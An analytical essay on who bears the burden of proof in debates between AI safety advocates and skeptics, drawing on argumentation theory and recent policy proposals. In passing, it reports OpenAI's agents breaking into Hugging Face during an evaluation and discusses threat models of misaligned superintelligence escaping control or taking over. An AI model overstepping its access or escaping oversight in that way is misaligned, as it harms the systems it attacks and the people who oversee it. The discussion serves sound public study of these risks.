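# The burden of proof in public debates between AI safety advocates and skeptics

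## What is a burden of proof, and who assigns it when there is no judge?

A burden of proof is an obligation to support a claim or else lose the dispute. Lawyers developed the idea for trials, and people now appeal to it in all kinds of arguments, including the debate about advanced artificial intelligence. Safety advocates hold that the technology poses a serious risk of catastrophe and that the risk justifies special precautions. Skeptics doubt the risk, or doubt that it justifies the precautions proposed. Much of their debate is about which side has to prove its case.

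Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, place the burden of proof "on companies to show that their AI products are safe", not on critics to show that they are unsafe. In *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, a writer for the magazine Skeptic instead questions a prediction of catastrophe. The writer quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen", and asks how obvious that is.

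In the simplest version of the debate, a safety advocate demands proof that AI is safe, and a skeptic demands proof that it is dangerous. If neither can provide it, the advocate concludes that AI development should stop and the skeptic concludes that it should continue. Each believes the other has lost, and nobody present has the authority to decide who is right.

Members of each camp disagree with one another. Yudkowsky expects extinction as the normal result of building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, grants that experts disagree about the probabilities but argues that an outcome as bad as extinction needs special attention anyway, if only to make sure that its probability is tiny. Some skeptics think such AI will never be built,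 while others expect it and trust people to correct its faults along the way. Still others concede a real danger but think the proposed restrictions would make things worse, so they can agree with Bengio about the facts and still oppose every law he supports.

### What a trial fixes in advance

In a criminal trial, the rules establish who must prove what before the case begins. The prosecutor carries the burden of proof. The standard of proof, which is how strong the support must be to meet that burden, is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption, which is the position that stands until someone meets the burden against it, is that the accused is innocent. Jurors who are still unsure at the end of the trial therefore acquit. In *Burden of Proof*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1988) attributes this preference for the accused to the judgement that convicting the innocent is a graver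 injustice than acquitting the guilty. Courts therefore accept that some guilty people will go free.

Who carries the burden of proof is a separate question from how much proof they must provide. In most American civil suits, the party making the claim still carries the burden but needs only a preponderance of the evidence. A few kinds of civil case require something between that and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The distinction matters for AI because skeptics sometimes interpret any demand that developers carry the burden as a demand for certainty. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject that reading on their book's website, where they answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They say a literal proof is probably impossible even in principle, since the people who wrote it might be wrong about how the real world works.

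The phrase "burden of proof" also covers two different duties, a distinction that Walton and Macagno (2010) take from evidence law in *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation*. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on an issue. If a party fails to do so, the judge can rule against it without asking the jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to have convinced the jury by the end of the trial. It stays with one party throughout, while the burden of production can pass back and forth. People arguing about AI often confuse the two. Someone who says "There is no evidence of danger" is complaining about production, and a single relevant laboratory result answers that complaint. The same result may not satisfy someone who says "The evidence does not convince me", which is a complaint about persuasion.

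Even in court, someone with authority has to assign the burden of proof, because logic alone does not determine who bears it. The prosecutor must prove guilt, but Walton notes that a defendant who pleads insanity must prove the insanity. He also describes a rule that bars accident victims from compensation if their own carelessness contributed to the injury. The factual question was the same everywhere, but some American states required the injured person to prove he had been careful, while England and other states required the defendant to prove that the injured person had been careless.

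In public debate, no one has the authority to assign the burden of proof. The logician Alfred Sidgwick raised this objection in 1884, and *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) revives it. Sidgwick held that no one is competent to frame the rules outside institutions that exist for special purposes. A speaker who ignores a burden suffers no penalty, except that the claim remains untested and an inquiring listener remains unconvinced. Telling opponents that they bear the burden therefore amounts to asking them to accept it.

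### Whoever asserts must prove

People usually appeal to the claimant rule, which requires whoever asserts something to prove it. Godden and Walton, following the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, trace it to Roman law, where the burden lay on the side making the allegation. The rule works well when one person asserts something and the other merely doubts it. A skeptic who tells an advocate "you haven't shown me that this is dangerous" has claimed nothing about AI and need not prove anything, but one who says "it will be fine" has made a claim about the future and must give reasons for it. Skeptics slip from the first remark to the second within a minute, and advocates do the same between "nobody knows that this is safe" and "this will kill us".

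A worse weakness of the rule is that it assigns the burden according to how the question is worded. If the motion is "Advanced AI poses an existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), the advocate is the claimant and the skeptic need only raise doubts. If the motion is "Advanced AI is safe enough to build", they swap roles, although neither has changed their mind. The same happens with policy motions. If the motion is "Governments should ban superintelligence", the advocate is the one asking for something, but if it is "Companies should be free to build superintelligence before showing that they can control it", the skeptic has to defend that freedom.

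*Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* is an unsigned summary of the arguments on that question. It attributes to Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the view that AI makers should have to satisfy independent experts first, as the seller of a new drug must. On that view the companies are the claimants, but when the question is whether to ban superintelligence, as in the title, Tegmark becomes the claimant because he has to make the case for a ban.

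Debate organisers can cancel the advantage of starting with a sympathetic audience by scoring each side on how much support it gains. Walton describes *The Great Debate*, a Canadian television programme that did this by having its audience vote before and after the speeches. In his notation, if the proponent's thesis rises in plausibility from *x* to *y* and the respondent's from *u* to *z*, the proponent wins when *y* − *x* > *z* − *u*. A side that loses support scores zero. Suppose 70 percent of an audience backs a motion at the start and 20 percent opposes it, and the final figures are 68 and 28. The opponents win, even though most of the audience still disagrees with them. This is a fair measure of who argued better on the night, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to ban something.

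### What already stands

Archbishop Richard Whately based the burden of proof on the existing state of things rather than on wording. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836 edition), he defined a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that a position holds until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He said this has nothing to do with probability. When courts presume a prisoner innocent, they do not suppose that most prisoners are innocent, and if they took his innocence for granted, they would release him at once.

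Whately argued for a presumption in favour of every existing institution. He accepted that many institutions, perhaps most, could be improved. But "a change is not a good in itself", so the person who wants one should show both that the present arrangement is inconvenient and that something better is possible. He thought this presumption a large advantage, and compared a debater who forgets it to a garrison that leaves a sound fortress to fight in the open. An accused man who tries to prove his innocence, when he could simply challenge his accuser, may end up looking guilty. The same reasoning helps explain much of the dispute over burdens in AI debates. A company that volunteers weak evidence of safety can look worse than one that only asks its critics to show the harm.

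Both skeptics and advocates can claim a presumption under Whately's theory. Where companies are already free to build AI, the advocate is the one asking for a change, so the presumption favours the skeptics. Whately also gives them a second presumption, since he held every restriction to be an evil in itself, which its defenders must show to be necessary. But the advocate can reply that a world in which humans are the most capable agents is a very old institution, and that the companies propose to end it. Whately saw that presumptions can conflict, that one can rebut another, and that they can differ from person to person. For example, an Anglican and a Presbyterian each have a presumption in favour of the church they already belong to. But he left no method for deciding which of two rival presumptions should prevail. Godden and Walton complain that he falls back on common sense at this point,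 and common sense is of little use when the two camps disagree about what counts as leaving things alone.

### Ignorance as a winning argument

Richard Gaskins, in his 1992 book *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse*, thought that fights over the burden of proof had become a habit of public life. Walton and Macagno quote his formula for the tactic, "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". An open textbook chapter, *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, gives the example of a pesticide maker that declares its product safe because the customer has no evidence that it isn't, and goes on selling. The maker offers no evidence either, but treats safety as the default. Both sides of the AI debate can argue this way, since "you cannot prove that it is dangerous, so build" and "you cannot prove that it is safe, so stop" have the same form.

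Gaskins believed that these arguments harden disputes. Klass and Faigenbaum (1994), in *The Enlightenment of Dialectics*, quote him as saying that modern tribunals seem to "sharpen existing divisions" when they should settle conflicts. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, distinguishes two ideas in Gaskins's book. The familiar idea is that burdens of proof are a response to uncertainty, and the more contentious one is that some burden-shifting arguments exploit ignorance about values. Ignorance about values is harder to resolve, and it is common in debates about AI. For example, no experiment will show how much danger a society may accept in return for new medicines.

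Evidence scholars were unimpressed. Ronald Allen (1994), in *Burdens of Proof, Uncertainty, and Ambiguity in Modern Legal Discourse*, replied that American specialists had studied burdens in depth for most of a century. He considered arguing from ignorance legitimate in court because judges have to decide without full knowledge and everyone learns the standard before the trial begins. This is a good defence of the practice in courts but a weaker one for television debates and opinion pages, where nobody announces a standard beforehand.

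Arguments from ignorance can also provide real evidence. Walton imagines that the FBI searches thoroughly for signs that a man is a Soviet spy and finds none. Investigators may reasonably conclude, for now, that he is not a spy. How much weight that conclusion deserves depends on how hard they looked, and the same is true of the claim that "nobody has found a catastrophic flaw in this system."

### People who have to decide anyway

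The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit built her theory of presumption around people who must act before an argument is settled. In her 1983 account, as Godden and Walton describe it, a person following a presumption rule who is given P proceeds as if Q, unless and until someone brings adequate evidence against Q. Such rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them", and they apply when information is missing or contradictory. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) gives an everyday example: if a friend misses a coffee date, you presume that he forgot, not that he meant to humiliate you.

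The account applies only to people who have a decision to make. A newspaper reader may suspend judgement about superintelligence indefinitely, but a minister considering a bill cannot, because shelving the bill is also a decision. The account also doesn't settle which way to decide. Its formula fits both "If nobody has shown that a system is safe, treat it as dangerous" and "If nobody has shown that a system is dangerous, treat it as safe." Choosing either default requires a separate justification, which may rest on evidence, morality or fair procedure. Ullmann-Margalit (2000), in *Reasoning Practically*, defends one presumption, in favour of being better informed, by asking whether following it would lead to better results in the long run than following its opposite. Advocates and skeptics could ask the same question about each other's defaults. They would then be arguing about consequences,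 which evidence can at least help to assess.

Who bears the burden of proof can depend on what the person deciding does when in doubt. Walton and Macagno discuss an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in A's property and B wants M to keep out. If M stays in doubt, he keeps his money, so A bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. Similarly, a legislature in doubt passes no new law, so AI development continues. But if a product needs a regulator's approval before release, the regulator's doubt keeps it off the market.

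Walton concludes that burdens vary with the kind of conversation. When two people try to persuade each other of a thesis, they fix the thesis at the start, and the burdens follow from it. When a group deliberates about what to do, he and Macagno argue, nobody has a burden until somebody makes a proposal. Debates on AI tend to start as persuasion ("is it a threat?") and turn into deliberation ("should we pause?") without anyone reassigning the burdens. Kock (2017), in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, objects to the idea that a party either has a burden or lacks one. His objection is strong for policy questions, since pausing and pressing on both have downsides that somebody ought to justify.

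In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford questioned whether burdens of proof belong in most discussion. A court has to reach a practical decision, so it needs a threshold for the evidence to meet. In much ordinary argument, people aim only to raise or lower one another's degree of belief, so no particular threshold need matter. Someone who enters a lecture thinking the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent and leaves thinking it is 6 percent has learned something, even though the lecturer has met no burden. Walton and Macagno reply that trials and everyday arguments share an underlying structure, with a main issue to settle and smaller duties attached to each move. Even if they do, that structure does not establish how sure a listener should be before believing something.

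If burdens belong to decisions, a person can think a claim is probably false and still think people should act on it. In Walton's example, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He may put the chance at one in twenty, but he will still point the gun away from people and check the chamber, and doing so doesn't mean he believes it is loaded. How low the chance can fall before the precaution stops being worth the trouble depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before anyone has proved harm, tries to address this question. Convincing people of a danger also doesn't, by itself, justify a particular response. Checking a chamber takes a few seconds and plainly works, but an advocate who convinces an audience that AI is dangerous still has to show that a given restriction would make it less so.

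## How do safety advocates argue that developers must prove safety?

Safety advocates give several reasons for placing the burden of proof on AI developers. Some compare AI with other dangerous products. Others argue that disaster is the expected outcome, cite the warnings of leading scientists, or object that nobody asked the people who would bear the risk. These arguments differ in how likely a catastrophe must be for them to succeed, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

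### Dangerous products

Drug companies must satisfy a regulator that a new medicine is safe before they can sell it, and aircraft makers must do the same before an airline can carry passengers. Software makers have mostly avoided such rules. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, notes that users typically have to agree to a contract in which the developer accepts no responsibility and guarantees nothing, even when they have paid for the software. He expects little better of future AI if the industry keeps these habits. Two years later, he and Hunt stated explicitly that the companies carry the burden of proof.

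Yampolskiy argues against relying on developers' own judgement because they have a conflict of interest. He points out that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and says a researcher whose salary and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that AI may be unsafe. Bengio makes the same point in economic terms. A catastrophe would be an externality, a cost that falls on everyone while the profits go to the company. He compares it with the harm from fossil fuels and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

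Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since proposed a detailed version of the rule. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and recommends regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release.

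Amodei does not make clear who would carry the burden of persuasion. In one sentence he wants to block models that "do not meet high standards of safety". Under that rule, which is the kind aircraft makers work under, a developer with inconclusive test results would have to wait. His list of specific measures is less strict. It says the government may block a model that it has determined "to present unacceptable risks", so a developer with inconclusive results could go ahead with the release. The developer would carry only a burden of production, which it would meet by submitting the model for testing.

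The product-safety argument does not require a high probability of catastrophe. Regulators make a company test a drug because drugs can do serious harm, and they do not first have to show that this particular drug is probably lethal.

The best objection to comparing AI with drugs is that the presumption against new drugs rests on experience. Amodei explains that regulators expect many new drugs to fail and many of those that work to have serious safety problems, which is partly why a candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the process. Regulators learned this pessimism from many past failures, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so it has no failure rate. Amodei also grants that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and he wants drug approval to become faster as AI produces better candidates. So he treats strict approval as a model for AI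 but an obstacle in medicine. He can defend both positions if the burden of proof should depend on the evidence about each kind of product, but then advocates need evidence about superintelligence, which a comparison with drugs cannot supply.

### Disaster as the expected result

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, claims to have that kind of evidence. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The reasoning has four steps:

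1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, because computers are faster than brains and people can copy and enlarge them easily.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

MIRI's researchers accept that nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, but deny that this is reassuring. In *The problem* (2025), the version they posted to the forum LessWrong, they argue that most of the goals such a system could have would be very bad for humans. They consider it a fallacy to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because the details are unknown. On this view, the optimist is making the special claim, by predicting that the system will have one of the few goals that people could survive.

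Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their thesis as losing control being "the default outcome of building superhuman AI". A forum post, *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, answers the common complaint that such claims are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. Its author suspects that optimists picture one particular story, perhaps from *The Terminator*, and find it improbable. The author thinks the broader claim that AI could be harmful is quite ordinary. This is a fair defence of that broader claim, but not of the much stronger claim that everyone dies.

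Critics' strongest objection is to the step about goals. Yampolskiy's catalogue of skeptical arguments includes the point that developers don't choose an AI at random from the space of possible minds. They train it, test it and discard the versions they dislike, so the share of all possible goals that would be deadly is weak evidence about the goals a trained system will have. MIRI answers that current training methods don't reliably produce the goals developers intend. The two sides then disagree about how well training works, which counting possible goals won't resolve.

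A reviewer in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence, but they think it offers stories that can't be falsified.

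The word "default" also has two meanings here. It can mean a prediction of what will probably happen if nobody intervenes, or a presumption, which, as Whately said, has nothing to do with probability. If MIRI's researchers can support their prediction, they have met the burden of proof and don't need to shift it. An unsupported prediction gives them no grounds for demanding that optimists disprove it.

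This argument needs a high probability of catastrophe. If a reader gives even odds to the pessimistic answer to each of the review's three questions and treats them as independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. That is alarming, but extinction would no longer be the expected outcome.

Some advocates rely on a more modest claim. The campaign group ControlAI, which has the support of more than 125 British lawmakers, bases its call for a prohibition in *Superintelligent AI* on the statement that "no method exists to contain or control such a system". Bengio likewise complains that people who tell him not to worry cannot offer a satisfactory method for controlling even current systems. It is reasonable to ask optimists for a method, since producing one would refute the claim. The claim also doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction. But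 it is only about the methods that exist now. Optimists who expect researchers to find one in time and advocates who expect them to fail both still need to give reasons.

### Warnings from scientists

In 2023 many AI researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. But the statement does not assign the burden of proof to anyone, so a government could agree with it and fund more safety research without placing any requirements on AI companies.

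Bengio wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", because the stakes are so high and the basic case for danger is plausible. He says most of the reassurances he hears fall well short of this, and many are the intuitions of people who feel certain but give no convincing chain of reasoning. He also argues that a government that waits for proof of danger may not have time to act on it, since nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up.

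Bengio's argument requires only that catastrophe be likely enough to take seriously, so it holds even though experts' estimates are very vague. MIRI quotes two estimates from Hinton, either of which would be an unacceptable risk in an aircraft. He said he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but he also said, in April 2024, that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50 percent.

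Experts have also sided with the skeptics. Yampolskiy quotes a panel that the main American association of AI researchers convened in 2009, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. If the burden of proof simply followed expert opinion, it would have fallen on safety advocates that year. Bengio has often debated his friend Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, who disagrees with him on some of these questions. Yampolskiy replies that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts", since knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone an authority on its safety, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. But Hinton and Bengio also made their names by building AI, so a rule that discounts LeCun for this reason would have to discount them too, at least in part. It would leave the question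 to safety researchers, many of whom entered the field because they were already worried.

Bengio admits that before ChatGPT, he and most of his colleagues thought capabilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. That mistake is evidence for his claim that nobody can rule out disaster. A skeptic could reply that people who missed this shouldn't be trusted to forecast extinction. That would be a good reply to someone who claimed to know that disaster is coming, but Bengio doesn't claim to know this.

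Other advocates ask for even less. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular one starts far below 1 percent, and only evidence can raise it. The critic is right about the method but also saw little or no evidence that such technology was close, a judgment that now looks wrong. As Amodei notes, AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

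A more serious gap in Bengio's standard is that it applies only to people who conclude there is nothing to worry about, and many skeptics don't. Someone might think the danger is real but consider a particular licensing law useless. Bengio would need a further argument to show that this person must also produce very strong evidence.

### The people who bear the risk

Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was 99 percent safe, people could still ask who gave a few companies permission to take the remaining chance with everyone's lives. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, raises this objection in Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he says. *The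 perpetual technological cage* gives a related reason for its author's decision to sign the institute's statement on superintelligence. It argues that unless people around the world agree to go ahead, everyone will bear the risks but only some will benefit.

This argument is about permission, so evidence alone cannot settle it. A developer who proved that the risk was 1 percent would still have to justify imposing it on the public. The argument applies to low risks but not negligible ones, because all drivers and factory owners impose some small risk on strangers without asking them.

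The best objection is that delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, patients would die because of a pause. An advocate can answer that exposing people to a new danger is worse than being slow to bring them a benefit. Most people probably accept some version of that distinction, but it becomes harder to defend as the number of patients grows.

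Requiring everyone to agree would let any one person stop anything. Advocates therefore tend to settle for broad public support, though this would let a majority that approves of superintelligence accept the risk on behalf of a minority that does not.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800 signatories that day, and the institute has since listed about 134,000. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Unlike the 2023 sentence, this is a rule about the burden of proof, and it combines a version of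 the product-safety argument with the argument from consent.

The Statement starts from the presumption that nobody may build superintelligence. This is stricter than drug law, which lets a company create a medicine and test it on volunteers before approval. Scientists couldn't build a superintelligence to test it, so they would have to judge its safety from theory and from weaker systems. The stricter rule is justified because an AI system can do harm while its makers are still testing it, whereas a medicine stays in the laboratory until someone takes it out. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

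It is less clear which systems the prohibition covers. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the introduction to the Statement itself, where the phrase is "essentially all cognitive tasks". AI could meet the first definition years before it meets the second, and in the meantime a company might be breaking the rule under the first while complying with it under the second.

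The signatories don't say who must produce the scientific consensus, and in principle anyone's research could contribute. But the prohibition continues as long as scientists remain in doubt, so the people who want to build superintelligence bear what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. They have to persuade both scientists and the public, and no agency is responsible for deciding when either has been persuaded. The signatories also don't say which scientists count, and the quarrel over the "wrong experts" suggests that the two sides would fight about this first.

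The standard of proof is vague as well. "Broad" consensus permits some dissent and "strong" support presumably means more than a bare majority, but the signatories give no figures. In the press release they describe quite different standards:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, asks for "adequate safety measures".
- Jon Wolfsthal, whom the release introduces as a National Security Council official, wants developers to "know" that the technology cannot escape human control before they unleash it.
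- Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

A careful company might meet Russell's standard, but perhaps no company could meet Bengio's, because even Yudkowsky and Soares think a literal proof of safety is probably impossible.

Russell also presents the proposal as an ordinary safety requirement for a technology whose own developers say it might cause human extinction, and denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Like Tegmark's comparison with new drugs, this puts the burden of proof on the developers. But the Statement also requires public support, which the public could refuse even after a system had passed every safety test. Meeting both conditions might still not be enough, because the signatories say only that the prohibition should not end before both are met.

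People can sign the Statement without thinking catastrophe is likely. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent can sign alongside someone who puts it at 95 percent, which may help explain why both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, signed. The drawback of this breadth is that the signatories don't give a shared argument for the prohibition. They are asking for a new restriction, so on Whately's theory they have a burden of proof of their own, and a list of concerns does not obviously meet it. Skeptics can add that a consensus about a machine nobody has built may never form, which would make a temporary prohibition permanent. The signatories could accept a permanent prohibition, since a drug that nobody can show to be safe stays off the market, but they would then have to defend giving up whatever benefits superintelligence might bring.

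The institute published a poll of Americans in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure. The 64 percent is better evidence of public opinion, but the poll covered only one country, while the argument from consent concerns everyone who would bear the risk.

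### A developer accepts part of the burden

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and wanted "third party evaluators to confirm this". He also committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, whether or not its competitors did the same, and called on governments to require them to.

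Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He writes that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In both years he expected the people who wanted a delay to show what it would achieve, and in 2026 he made that case himself.

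Amodei accepts a substantial burden of production. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei concedes "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators inside the company could see what it had left out. Amodei accepts less of the burden of persuasion. He lists the evaluators' duties as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether models are aligned. Stopping a model is not on the list, and he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

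In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that the industry would be judging itself. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf answers that they work inside banks only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, more than modern bank regulators.

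Events at OpenAI partly supported Karpf's argument. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Anthropic's pledge, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI had no obligation to go beyond that arrangement.

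Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had proposed in June letting the government block releases. In November Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Karpf's suspicion that Anthropic favours rules that suit Anthropic is harder to dismiss. In October, Mowshowitz had criticised a leaked bill drafted by the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei wrote in the November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

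Amodei's position in that essay is still far from the Statement's. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risk "to precisely zero" but believes that careful companies can make it very small, and says that if Anthropic stopped believing this, "we would stop". So Anthropic will keep building unless it becomes convinced, by its own judgment of the evidence, that safe AI is impossible, whereas the Statement's signatories want nobody to build superintelligence until scientists are convinced that it is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The claimant rule would require Amodei to give that argument.

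## How do skeptics argue that those who warn must prove danger?

Skeptics generally think safety advocates carry the burden of proof, but they disagree about what advocates have to prove. Some deny the danger and ask for evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Others accept that it might, and want advocates to show that a particular restriction would reduce the danger enough to justify its drawbacks. Dean Ball makes this second kind of argument against licensing AI developers. So if a model tried to escape its developers' control, that would prove wrong the skeptics who had called it impossible, but not those who object that licensing doesn't work.

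### The demand for a testable hypothesis

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He says that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. He complains that when he asks advocates for evidence, they mostly answer that he can't prove it won't happen. He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

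These are reasonable things to ask of someone who wants a law. If no observation could count against the claim of danger, a government that restricted AI because of that claim would never have a reason to lift the restriction. Advocates can describe a danger zone, as Amodei tried to do by proposing to test models for four specific dangers. It is harder to falsify the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, or the claim that it would be safe, since nobody can safely build one to find out.

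If Andreessen had only expressed doubt, he would have nothing to prove under the claimant rule, but he also claims that AI "will not destroy the world". His reason, that AI isn't alive, is weak. A chess program isn't alive and still plays to win, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive either. In his notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen first promises AI tutors with infinite patience and compassion, then dismisses the idea that a program could want anything. Jacobs is criticising only the argument, since he too sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

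Andreessen also questions the advocates' motives. He says some are sincere reformers, but others are executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors, or experts whose salaries depend on alarm. Yampolskiy says much the same about AI developers, and Andreessen's own firm invests in technology companies. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's claims, but since people on both sides have one, it can't determine who should carry the burden of proof.

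### Past scares

According to Andreessen, every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of such episodes. He adds that commentators predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever. If warnings about technology are usually wrong, it makes sense to ask for evidence before doing anything drastic in response to a new one.

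How much to discount a new alarm depends on how often earlier ones were right, which a collection of false alarms can't show. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a new technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Public health scientists, for example, correctly warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people. Andreessen himself grants that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

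The record is even less informative about extinction. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so we can learn little from the lack of one. Our survival shows that electric lighting and radio weren't deadly, but we need some further reason to think that superintelligence resembles them.

### What counts as extraordinary

Skeptics often appeal to a saying that the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Probability theory gives it an exact meaning:

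odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who initially gives a claim a 1 in 10 chance of being true needs a ratio of 9 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of 999. The same laboratory result could therefore convince the first person and barely change the second person's mind, without either making a mistake.

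Sagan's rule is good advice about how to change one's mind, but people can't apply it until they have decided what is ordinary. A skeptic who compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, will find extinction an extraordinary prediction. But if an advocate compares AI with the arrival of a more capable species, the extraordinary prediction is that humans will stay in charge. Citing the rule won't help either side until they discuss which comparison is better.

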